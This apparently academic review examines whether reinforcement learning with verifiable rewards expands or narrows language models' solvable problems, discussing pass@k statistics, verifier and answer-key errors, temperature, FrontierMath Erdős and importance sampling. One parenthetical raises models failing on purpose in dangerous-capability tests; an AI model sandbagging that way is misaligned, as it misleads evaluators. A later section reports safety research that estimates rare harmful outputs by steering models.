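Apart from the puzzles, Wu and colleagues compared ProRL's first version with its base model on 3,404 questions. They used 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects, including science, coding and factual recall. Both models solved 2,400 questions at least once, ProRL alone solved 36, the base model alone solved 163, and neither solved 805.

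ProRL's failures imply that its p is below about 0.037% on each of the 56 mathematics questions among the 163, and below about 0.15% on each of the other 107. If training had changed nothing, a split of 163 to 36 would almost never occur by chance.

Some of the 163 losses are probably noise, but noise should produce about as many gains as losses. Even if all 36 gains were noise, chance would explain only about 36 of the losses and leave roughly 127 unexplained, though the counts don't show which questions those are.

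The counts also don't show how much ability was lost. The base model may have solved one question a thousand times in 8,192 attempts and another only once, and both would count as lost if ProRL failed on them. Showing that ProRL had lost a mathematics question at a 1% threshold would require the base model to solve it about 100 times, enough to put the base model's p above 1% with 95% confidence.

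Wu and colleagues summarize the gains by dividing the 36 newly solved questions by all 2,436 that ProRL solved, which gives 1.5%. This figure looks especially small because the base model had already solved most of the questions, leaving few to gain. ProRL solved 4.3% of the 841 questions that the base model missed, and missed 6.4% of the 2,563 that the base model solved. ProRL still lost more questions than it gained, but the two rates are much closer than the two totals.

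Losses also outnumber gains for every other model in the study, but the sign test used earlier gives clear evidence of an imbalance for only some of them.

| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved | p-value from sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | below 0.001 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | below 0.001 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.003 |
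| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | below 0.001 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 0.14 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 1.0 |

The results for the last three are compatible with no overall change, and the result for the 14-billion-parameter AceReason model would not pass the usual cutoff after correction for eight tests. The two ProRL versions share a base model, so they aren't independent examples. The table supports the claim that RLVR often reduces the number of problems a model solves at these budgets, but not that it always does.

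Wu and colleagues also followed one training run through ten checkpoints, with 256 attempts per question. On OlympiadBench, coverage fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, mostly after the halfway point. A fall that continues over several checkpoints is hard to attribute to luck. They describe temporary gains on AIME 2025 and Minerva, but on each benchmark the best checkpoint solved only one more question than the base model, a difference that could easily be noise.

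They also looked for signs of these changes in the models' probabilities, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. ProRL assigned these solutions lower probabilities than the base model did on questions that only the base model had solved, and higher probabilities on questions that only ProRL had solved. This supports the idea that some of the changes are real, but the second result comes only from OlympiadBench, where the first version of ProRL gained just three questions.

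### Why training would lose a solution

It is not obvious why rewarding correct answers should make any problem harder to solve. Wu and colleagues prove that it wouldn't if training could make an ideal update to each question separately. Suppose the goal is to raise the success rate while staying as close as possible to the base model's distribution, as measured by KL divergence. The best solution multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, written e^β, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the base model's success probability is c, the new one is

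e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

which is never below c. With a factor of 100, a success probability of 0.1% becomes about 9.1%, and one in a million becomes about one in 10,000.

The ideal update also produces no answer that the base model couldn't produce, though the first of those increases would count as expansion at a threshold of 1%. The losses must therefore come from differences between actual training and the ideal.

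*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation of how training can make a model less likely to find rare correct answers. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a problem correctly, eight generated answers will all be wrong 92.3% of the time, and the correctness reward then provides no signal. Updates from other problems still change the same parameters and make the model's output more concentrated. If this makes the rare correct answer less likely before training has reinforced it, the model has even less chance of finding it in the next round.

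Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems three times with ordinary GRPO and three times with a safeguard. The safeguard samples eight answers from the original base model for each training problem. If any is correct, the model gets the usual GRPO update on that problem. If all are wrong, training instead penalises the model for moving away from the base model's distribution on that problem.

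| Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, mean of three runs | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the safeguard, mean of three runs | 29.0% | 73.0% |

On the whole test set, ordinary GRPO left pass@256 almost unchanged. Zhou then sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate, measured on a separate set of samples to avoid counting the same lucky successes twice. On "boundary" problems, where that rate was between roughly 0.2% and 10%, ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 problems that the base model had solved, while GRPO with the safeguard lost 91.

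The safeguarded runs are a useful control for noise. They had the same budget and the same base-model results, so unlucky sampling would have produced losses there as well. Since they lost only 91 problems, most of the 654 probably reflect a real fall in p. (A separate table in the paper gives 201 losses for ordinary GRPO across "all" problems. That can't include the 654, so the two figures presumably describe different sets.)

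The fall in p may still be modest. Ordinary GRPO reduced pass@256 on the boundary problems by 39 points. If the base model's p had been 1% on every one of them, a drop to about 0.3% would be enough to cause this. Under Zhou's account, in which training nearly eliminates some correct solutions, p would fall much further on some problems and not at all on others. Sampling the lost problems several thousand more times would help distinguish the two explanations.

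With the safeguard, the model scored 3.9 points above its base at pass@256. Preserving the base model's successes couldn't raise the score above the base's, so the trained model must have solved some problems that the base model missed in its 256 attempts. But Zhou does not claim that the method finds new kinds of solution, and says that doing so would require something else, such as distillation or search. Under that reading, training raised small success probabilities that the base model already had.

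### Help from a teacher

Training on someone else's solutions can help with problems where the model has no correct solutions of its own to reinforce. Wu and colleagues compared this with RLVR by training the same Qwen model on the same mathematics dataset with each method, then sampling 256 answers per question. Across five benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, gained 97 questions that the base model had missed and lost 46 that it had solved. RLVR with an algorithm called DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. Since supervised fine-tuning gained more questions, RLVR's poor result wasn't due to a lack of questions left to gain.

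Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine imitation of a stronger model with reinforcement learning. They first sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to a few dozen of these, and the model learns to imitate them. They then train the model with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran three rounds of this on five models, using between 60 and 103 of the stronger model's solutions per model in total.

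Pass@256 serves as a proxy for the boundary. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised it by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 cases where a base model had failed to solve a test problem, the trained models solved 226. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so by subtraction the trained models also failed in 38 cases that their base models had solved.

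This is the best recent evidence that a training process involving reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve many more problems at a fixed sampling budget. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that teachers help, and the paper's results for ordinary RLVR mostly agree with theirs. Those results vary a lot, though. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a higher score than the curriculum achieved, but lowered Llama's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

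Not all of the 226 new successes represent expansion, even at a low threshold. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures show only that p is below 1.16%. The Llama base model's score on MATH500 was still climbing quickly, from 56.8% at 64 attempts to 73.6% at 256, or about 8 points per doubling. At that pace, a second run of the same base model would appear to gain around 40 of the 500 problems. Llama accounts for 90 of the 226 new successes, so noise could explain a good part of them.

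The numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are also inconsistent. The benchmark scores imply that the base model missed 53 of the 560 test problems, but the table of unsolved problems lists 86. The totals over all five models agree fairly well with the scores, so the general direction of the result is probably right, but the counts for individual models should be treated with caution.

A bigger concern is that the tests may have understated what the base models could do. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's much smaller base model solved 83.3% with the same number of attempts. A larger reasoning model from the same company is unlikely to be so much worse. Perhaps the software cut off its answers too early, in which case its failures are weak evidence of what it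 could solve with enough room to reason. Yang found that such cutoffs can account for most of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning.

Fresh samples from the base models, with a generous length limit, would test the claim. If the base models failed another 1,024 times in each of the 226 cases, their p would be below about 0.82% in all the cases simultaneously. That would be strong evidence that these problems had been outside a 1% boundary.

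## When a recorded success or failure misleads

Larger samples help only if the recorded successes and failures reflect what the model can do. A verifier can pass an answer that the model guessed. The set of solved problems then includes one the model can't solve, and the count is no longer a lower bound on ability. A model can also fail because the software stopped it early or the prompt was unclear, and more samples under the same conditions may never show that this was the cause.

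### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each try, so with 1,024 tries it would have a 64% chance of solving any given problem (1 − 0.999^1,024). On a 30-problem exam, it would solve about 19. With 8,192 tries per problem, it would almost certainly solve all 30. Wu, Xuan and colleagues sampled a base model 8,192 times per problem and it solved 93.3% of the problems, so its score alone can't rule out guessing.

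The number of correct answers is more informative than whether there were any. Guessing uniformly at random, with a one in 1,000 chance of success each time, would produce six or more correct answers out of 1,024 on a given problem less than 0.1% of the time. But models are more likely to guess numbers that look plausible for the question, so their guesses may succeed far more often than that on some problems and almost never on others.

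Yue and colleagues tried to remove guessable problems from AIME 2024. They asked a base model for answers without reasoning and dropped the 12 of 30 problems it got right only occasionally, in under about 5% of tries. The base model still overtook the trained model on the other 18 as k grew, so the 12 dropped problems don't explain why the curves cross.

They then read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest solved problems, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25 and had a valid chain for 23. On the filtered AIME problems, they set aside one of the base model's seven because its answer skipped steps. The base model had a valid chain for five of the remaining six, and the trained model had one for four of its six.

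The GSM8K check is good evidence that the base model's rare successes there were mostly genuine. The AIME check is much weaker evidence, because five out of six is compatible with a true share as low as 42% at 95% confidence, and the check covers only problems that survived the filter.

Whether a recorded success is real also depends on what counts as valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues print as correct an AIME solution that contains two errors. The problem concerns residents who own up to four kinds of item. The four totals add up to 2,024, but the model writes 1,924, and later writes 805 where it needs 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the final answer, 73, is right. A teacher might give this solution most of the marks, but a strict checker would reject it.

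### Judging the reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-Pass@K. It counts an answer only if the final result is correct and a judge approves the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The formula is the usual pass@k estimator, except that c is the number of answers that meet both conditions.

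One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every budget up to 1,024 answers. In one rejected answer, to a problem about a rhombus drawn on a hyperbola, the base model assumes that the rhombus is a square, puts its center in the wrong place, and still arrives at the correct result of 480.

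Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR extends the reasoning boundary, but the difference between the trained and base models was small on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The metric also doesn't solve the statistical problem, because even if none of the base model's 1,024 answers is approved, the model might still be able to produce a valid one.

A bigger objection is that the judge is a language model, with eight billion parameters. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes, so they collect three verdicts on each answer and check some cases by hand. If the judge wrongly approved 10% of flawed answers and its mistakes were independent, requiring three approvals would cut this to 0.1%. But a model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again, so the actual reduction is probably smaller.

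*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested the judge by changing one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer unchanged. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges were no better at detecting the change. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. This fits a finding in *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) that three leading models gave high marks for completeness to solutions with large gaps.

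A single wrong number that later steps ignore is closer to a typo than to mistaking a rhombus for a square, and a human grader might forgive it too. Judges also reject many answers from older models. In the audit, ordinary pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@K by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models, which includes the Qwen2.5 family that Wen and colleagues studied, but by only 4.1 points for newer models.

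Wen and colleagues have therefore shown that some of the base model's successes on AIME were guesses, but their estimate of the remaining gap relies on a judge that often misses errors. Grades from people who don't know which model wrote each answer would be better evidence.

### Weak tests and wrong answer keys

A wrong program can pass its unit tests if it fails only on inputs that the tests leave out. Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both treat code as largely safe from guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of unit tests by luck. That holds for random programs, but not for ones that are almost right. If a model writes such an almost-right program once in 500 answers, an evaluator who draws 1,024 answers has an 87% chance of recording at least one false success. Evaluations that draw many samples therefore need better verifiers, because a flaw that rarely affects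 a single attempt can decide the result over 1,000 attempts.

A wrong answer key can fail correct solutions and pass incorrect ones. Suppose the key to a problem gives 73 and the true answer is 78. Every correct solution fails, and a model can pass only by making a mistake that happens to produce 73. A base model that makes many different mistakes may eventually pass, while a trained model that reliably answers 78 fails every time.

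Verifiers can also reject correct work. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give an example from another benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, where each problem has its own checking program. In July 2026, the benchmark's maintainers removed two of roughly 50 problems because their programs would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. They also estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, which makes p zero on those problems for any model.

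### Different temperatures, different problems

Even with a perfect verifier, a run of failures limits p only for the prompt, temperature, token limit, tools and answer-extraction method that the evaluator used. (A model might also fail on purpose, which matters most in tests for dangerous abilities.)

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of AIME 2025 problems with 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. When they counted a problem as solved if the model solved it at any of 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2, the score was 73.3%, or four more problems out of 30.

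The second figure is based on about 12 times as many answers, so some gain was likely even if temperature made no difference. The researchers therefore drew 13,312 answers per problem at a single temperature. This produced new correct answers, but a GPT-5 judge rated the reasoning behind them invalid. Mixing temperatures, by contrast, improved the score by 6.67 points, or two problems. The single-temperature test is a sensible control, though it again relies on a model judge.

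Their example of a single problem is less persuasive. The model gave two correct answers out of 1,024 at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the chance of a correct answer were the same at both temperatures, two successes would fall in the same run half the time. They use this kind of evidence to class problems as solvable only at certain temperatures, which repeats the mistake of subtracting one observed set of solved problems from another.

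Some of the reported gains may also come from guessing. The largest, 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B, was on Hi-ToM, a set of multiple-choice questions about what characters believe. If a model keeps choosing the same wrong option, raising the temperature may be enough to make it choose the right one eventually.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the effect of temperature more carefully. Using four models, they typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak across temperatures, and the best temperature varied between questions. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some sampling budgets, but most of this advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the budget.

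An evaluator can often make up for a poor temperature by drawing more samples. Orly and colleagues call a temperature efficient for a question if it gives at least half the success rate of the best temperature. When the success rate p is small, an efficient temperature needs at most about twice as many samples as the best one. Temperatures that aren't efficient can need many more.

### Giving the base model a better chance

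Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. With 128 answers per problem at one temperature, the base model solved fewer AIME 2025 problems than the trained model. With 128 answers at each of several temperatures, it solved 27 of the 30 problems, the same number as the trained model, and each model solved one problem that the other missed. However, they sampled the trained model only at a temperature of 1.4, not across the same range. The result shows that the original gap was weak evidence that training had expanded the model's capability boundary, but it doesn't show that the two models have the same boundary.

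Changing how a base model is sampled can also close its gap with a trained model at one attempt. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that spends extra computing on each answer from a base model. Its accuracy with one answer per problem nearly matched that of a GRPO-trained model on the kind of task used in training, and sometimes exceeded it on other tasks. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) develops the approach by concentrating the extra computing where the model is most uncertain. These methods make the base model's already likely answers even more likely, without further training or a verifier. A trained model's advantage at one attempt may therefore reflect only how the evaluator sampled from the base model, although these methods require more computing per answer.

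A comparison between a base model and its RLVR-trained version can be unfair even when both are tested under the same conditions. Yue and colleagues gave both models the prompt from RLVR training, which only the trained model had been trained on. They chose a temperature of 0.6 because it suited both models. A shared temperature of 1.2 would have favored the trained model, since they found that the base model did worse above 1.0 while the trained model stayed fairly stable.

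Token limits can matter even more. Taşaltı and colleagues found that raising the limit, with the model's parameters fixed, changed pass@64 by more than 50 points. That is larger than almost any gain from training in the dispute over RLVR.

### Two solved problems or five

FrontierMath Erdős, a recent test on unsolved mathematics, shows how much a count of successes can depend on the test conditions even when false successes are very unlikely. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all open as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A false success would require a bug in the checking software or a mistake in translating the conjecture into Lean.

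Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an official run in which five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Across the official run and all additional attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five. The additional attempts had larger budgets, varied the agent setup (the tools and instructions around the model) and repeated many of the problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

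| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two problems make up the official score. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, but a bigger budget doesn't fully explain them. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at an older model's rates. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572.

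For problem 1, the budget explains the whole difference. The model disproved it during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the true cost, $405, was over the limit. For problem 548, the official attempt failed at a cost of at least $545, while another attempt succeeded for $363, so chance or the agent setup must have mattered. For problem 571, the successful attempt cost more than the official one, so the budget could explain the difference, but so could chance.

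The failures show very little about individual problems. Epoch AI's team completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, between two and five on each, without a success. Three failures on one conjecture show only, with 95% confidence, that the model's chance of solving it on a given attempt is below 63%. Epoch AI suggests that a later model that fails on a problem an earlier one solved is presumably weaker at mathematics. A single failed attempt is weak evidence of this at best, since GPT-6 Astra itself failed two of its three attempts at problem 548.

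The model may also have found arguments that it couldn't write in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked. The score therefore measures whether the model can both find a proof and write it in Lean within a budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. They show that those 17 problems were solvable, but not that GPT-6 Astra would have solved them with more attempts.

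### Errors that favor one model

An error that affected both models equally would do less harm to a comparison. Most of these errors don't.

| Source of error | Effect on the observed solved set | Model it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesses | too large | base, because its answers vary more |
| Weak tests | too large | trained, if training rewarded the same loophole |
| Wrong answer key | too small, with some false successes | base, because its mistakes vary more |
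| Correct answers rejected | too small | the weaker model, since the stronger one loses more successes |
| Prompt taken from training | too small | trained |
| One temperature for both | too small | whichever model it suits |
| Tight token limit | too small | the model with shorter answers |

In the RLVR dispute, Yue and colleagues' prompt favored the trained model, so the base model's high scores at large k are more convincing than they would be with a prompt chosen to help it. But guessing helped the base model more, so those scores are less convincing on AIME than on code, where a guess is less likely to succeed.

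False successes by the trained model and avoidable failures by the base model are the errors most likely to undermine a claim that training expanded a model's capabilities. To check for both, researchers can return to the problems that only the trained model solved, read its successful answers, and retest the base model with the prompt, temperature and token limit that suit it best. They should choose those settings on other problems, because trying many settings on the retested ones gives the base model extra chances to guess the right answer.

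## Evidence other than more samples

It takes about three million failed samples on a single problem to show that a base model's p is below one in a million. Researchers can sometimes learn as much without generating those samples. The model's token probabilities can help show that a problem was within its reach, but showing that a problem was out of reach usually requires some knowledge of the training data or the task.

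### Scoring the trained model's answers

A language model can compute the probability of text it didn't write. Researchers can take a correct answer from the trained model, run it through the base model once, and multiply the probabilities that the base model gives to its tokens. The product is the chance that the base model would write exactly that answer in one sample. Since p is the sum of these chances over all correct answers, each one is a lower bound on p if researchers compute it with the same temperature and truncation settings that define p.

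The bound can be useful when answers are short. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer of L tokens has a probability of 1/perplexity^L. At a perplexity of 1.2, a 20-token answer has a probability of 2.6%, a 50-token answer about 1 in 9,100, and a 2,000-token solution about 10^−158. Adding the probabilities of a thousand different such solutions only raises the bound to about 10^−155.

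Such a tiny probability doesn't show that the problem is out of reach, because nearly every long answer the base model writes is about as improbable. The total probability of a correct answer, p, also depends on how many correct answers there are. If a 2,000-token solution has about 520 places where either of two wordings would do equally well, it has more than 10^156 variants. If each has a probability of about 10^−158, together they could make p 1% or more.

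### The perplexity argument

Yue and colleagues used perplexity to argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and drew 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RLVR-trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower part of the range for its own answers. They concluded that the trained model's answers are "highly likely to be generated by the base model".

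The result does show that the trained model writes text with low perplexity under the base model, as we would expect from sharpening. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so a single very unlikely step can have little effect on it. Suppose a 2,000-token solution would have a perplexity of 1.200 if not for one essential token, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity to only 1.208. If every correct solution needs the same step, the base model's p is at most about one in a million, even though its perplexity on the solution looks normal.

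The test also provides little evidence about the problems in dispute. The base model solved all 19 AIME problems that this trained model solved, and those successes are better evidence of its ability than any perplexity score. It would be more useful to test a problem that only the trained model solved, such as one that Yue and colleagues list from a coding benchmark. The comparison also doesn't separate the models' correct answers from their wrong ones, which can have low perplexity too.

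Researchers could look for the step in a correct solution that the base model finds hard. They could give the model the first part of the solution, have it complete the rest many times, and then repeat this with a longer part. If its success rate jumps from near zero to 50% after a particular sentence is added, that sentence contains the hard step. They would still have to find out how often the base model reaches that step unaided and whether it can solve the problem another way.

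### Weighting the trained model's samples

Importance sampling estimates the base model's p from answers that a different model wrote. The trained model is a natural choice, since it may solve a problem half the time when the base model almost never does. Write P_base(y) and P_trained(y) for the probabilities that the two models give to an answer y. Then

p = Σ P_base(y) = Σ P_trained(y) × [P_base(y) / P_trained(y)]

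where both sums run over the correct answers. The right-hand side is an average over the trained model's samples. Researchers therefore draw N answers from the trained model, give each correct one a weight of P_base(y)/P_trained(y), give each wrong one a weight of zero, and divide the total by N.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the condition for this to work, which here is that the trained model must give a positive probability to every correct answer the base model could produce. Ordinary softmax sampling meets the condition, but top-p sampling from the trained model can break it by removing some of those answers. The estimate would then be too low, because it would converge to the base model's chance of producing one of the correct answers that remain.

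The estimator is right on average when the condition holds, but the estimate from a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the base model solves a problem by algebra in 0.1% of attempts and by geometry in 0.9%, so p is 1%. After training, the model solves it by algebra in half of its attempts and by geometry in only one in a million. For simplicity, assume that all solutions of the same kind have the same weight. Each algebra solution then has a weight of 0.002, and each geometry solution has a weight of 9,000.

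If each run draws 1,000 samples from the trained model, about 999 runs in 1,000 contain no geometry solution and give an estimate near 0.1%, a tenth of the true value. About one run in 1,000 does contain one and gives an estimate of about 9, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate's expected value is exactly 1%, but a researcher who does only one run will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low.

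RLVR makes this kind of error likely, because it often concentrates a model's answers on fewer approaches. A low estimate of the base model's p also makes the training look more like expansion.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the trained model's success probability, the variance of the estimate is

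(p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how differently the two models distribute their probability among correct answers. The first term is small if the trained model succeeds often. The second disappears if training has raised the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, as in the ideal update that Wu, Xuan and colleagues analysed. Importance sampling therefore works best when training has only sharpened the model evenly, and worst when it has changed which solutions the model prefers.

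Researchers can't check for this just by looking at the weights in their sample. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights can look stable even if whole groups of correct answers are missing, since a missing answer contributes no weight. Long answers also make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product over tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by an average of 1% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 440 million after 2,000 tokens.

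Drawing half of the samples from the base model makes the method much safer. The weight becomes P_base(y) divided by the average of P_base(y) and P_trained(y), which is never more than 2. In the example, 500 of the 1,000 answers would come from the base model, and on average four or five of them would be correct geometry solutions. But if only one in 100,000 of the base model's answers were such a solution, those 500 would probably contain none.

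A high estimate is more informative than a low one. The estimate is never negative and its average is p, so it can be 20 or more times p at most 5% of the time. Therefore, with 95% confidence, p is above one-twentieth of the estimate. An estimate of 20% would put p above 1% and rule out expansion at a 1% threshold. There is no similar upper bound, because a low estimate may only mean that the sample missed most of the base model's solutions.

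### Tests on rare outputs

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first gave five models 313 harmful requests and drew 10,000 answers to each request by plain repeated sampling. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them across the 10,000 samples.

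To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then weighted the unsafe version's answers. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. If those 500 samples came from the original model, they would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

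Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had less success with that method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they compared it with Twisted SMC, which learns to steer partly written answers towards the target, and with their own method. The table gives estimates averaged over five runs of 1,024 samples each.

| Harmful content | Rate in 10,000 ordinary samples | Twisted SMC | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
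|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Five of the six estimates from the two older methods are too low, including one of zero. This may be partly because neither method made disinformation more common in its samples than in ordinary ones. Ordinary sampling would have been a reasonable alternative, since with 1,024 answers and a true rate of 2.59%, its standard error is about a fifth of that rate.

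Another of their experiments is closer to the example with algebra and geometry. They used the two older methods to find extremely toxic stories from a small story-writing model, and both methods estimated the probability of such stories to within 8%. Then they reused the same samples with a looser definition of toxic. The true probability under that definition was about 1 in 3,500, but the estimates were 58% and 61% too low because the methods had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition. A trained model that has specialised in one kind of solution could give a similarly low estimate of the base model's p.

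The weighted ensemble avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model. It pauses at intervals, groups the partly written answers, and copies those in rare or promising groups while dropping some of the others. Each copy has a smaller weight, so the final estimate is still right on average. With the looser definition of toxic, its estimates were mostly within 2% of the true probability. But for one story prompt, where the probability was about 1 in 80,000, its best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. On mathematics problems, it would also need a good way to tell which unfinished solutions are promising.

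Much rarer events can be measured if they are simple enough. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that a chosen token would appear in a passage of up to 50 tokens, even when it was as low as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion passages to measure that to within 10%. Yang and colleagues instead altered the weights of GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters to make the chosen token more common, then corrected for the change. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the work of altering the model. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

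To check these estimates, Yang and colleagues sampled passages from the original model and, at each step before the chosen token appeared, recorded the probability that it would come next. Summing those probabilities gives a positive estimate from every passage, even if the token never appears. The standard error for the rarest events was about 1%. Researchers could do something similar on mathematics problems by sampling the base model's reasoning, then computing the probability of the correct final number instead of sampling the answer. That would reduce the noise, but it would also count lucky guesses.

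In these tests, the event was a single token or a label from an automatic judge. A correct proof may need thousands of tokens and several unlikely steps, so the large savings on token events may not carry over to proofs. For now, importance sampling is probably more useful for refuting a claim of expansion than for supporting one.

### Skills kept out of the training data

Researchers who control the training data can know, without relying on samples, that a base model never saw a skill. Suppose they invent a rule that turns any word into a string of eight letters, and they keep the rule out of both the training data and the prompt. The model can only guess. If all strings are equally likely, its p is 1 in 26^8, or about 1 in 209 billion. No sampling experiment could put the upper bound on p that low.

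RLVR couldn't teach this function either if the reward depends only on the final answer, because there would be almost no successes to reinforce. In experiments on composed skills, researchers therefore usually make sure the model can learn the individual functions, and keep only certain combinations out of training. This makes success possible, but it weakens the evidence that the base model couldn't already do the task. As with the twenty-step task, a model that sometimes gets each function right will sometimes get the whole chain right, even if it has never seen the functions together.

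*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both used only problems that chain exactly three functions, such as f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). On unseen chains of two to eight functions, models trained with reinforcement learning were on average 40.3 points more accurate than models with fine-tuning alone. They also improved by 43.7 points on single functions, which had never appeared alone in training.

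That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach skills that a model can recombine, but it doesn't show that the starting model couldn't solve the new chains. In a comparison of training data, accuracy on unseen chains reached 42.6% after reinforcement learning on chained problems and 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single functions. The reported gains imply that the fine-tuned model started at 4.8%. If its p were 4.8% on every chain, it would solve about 96% of them within 64 attempts. But the average could also include many chains with a p near zero, and only results for individual problems would show whether it does.

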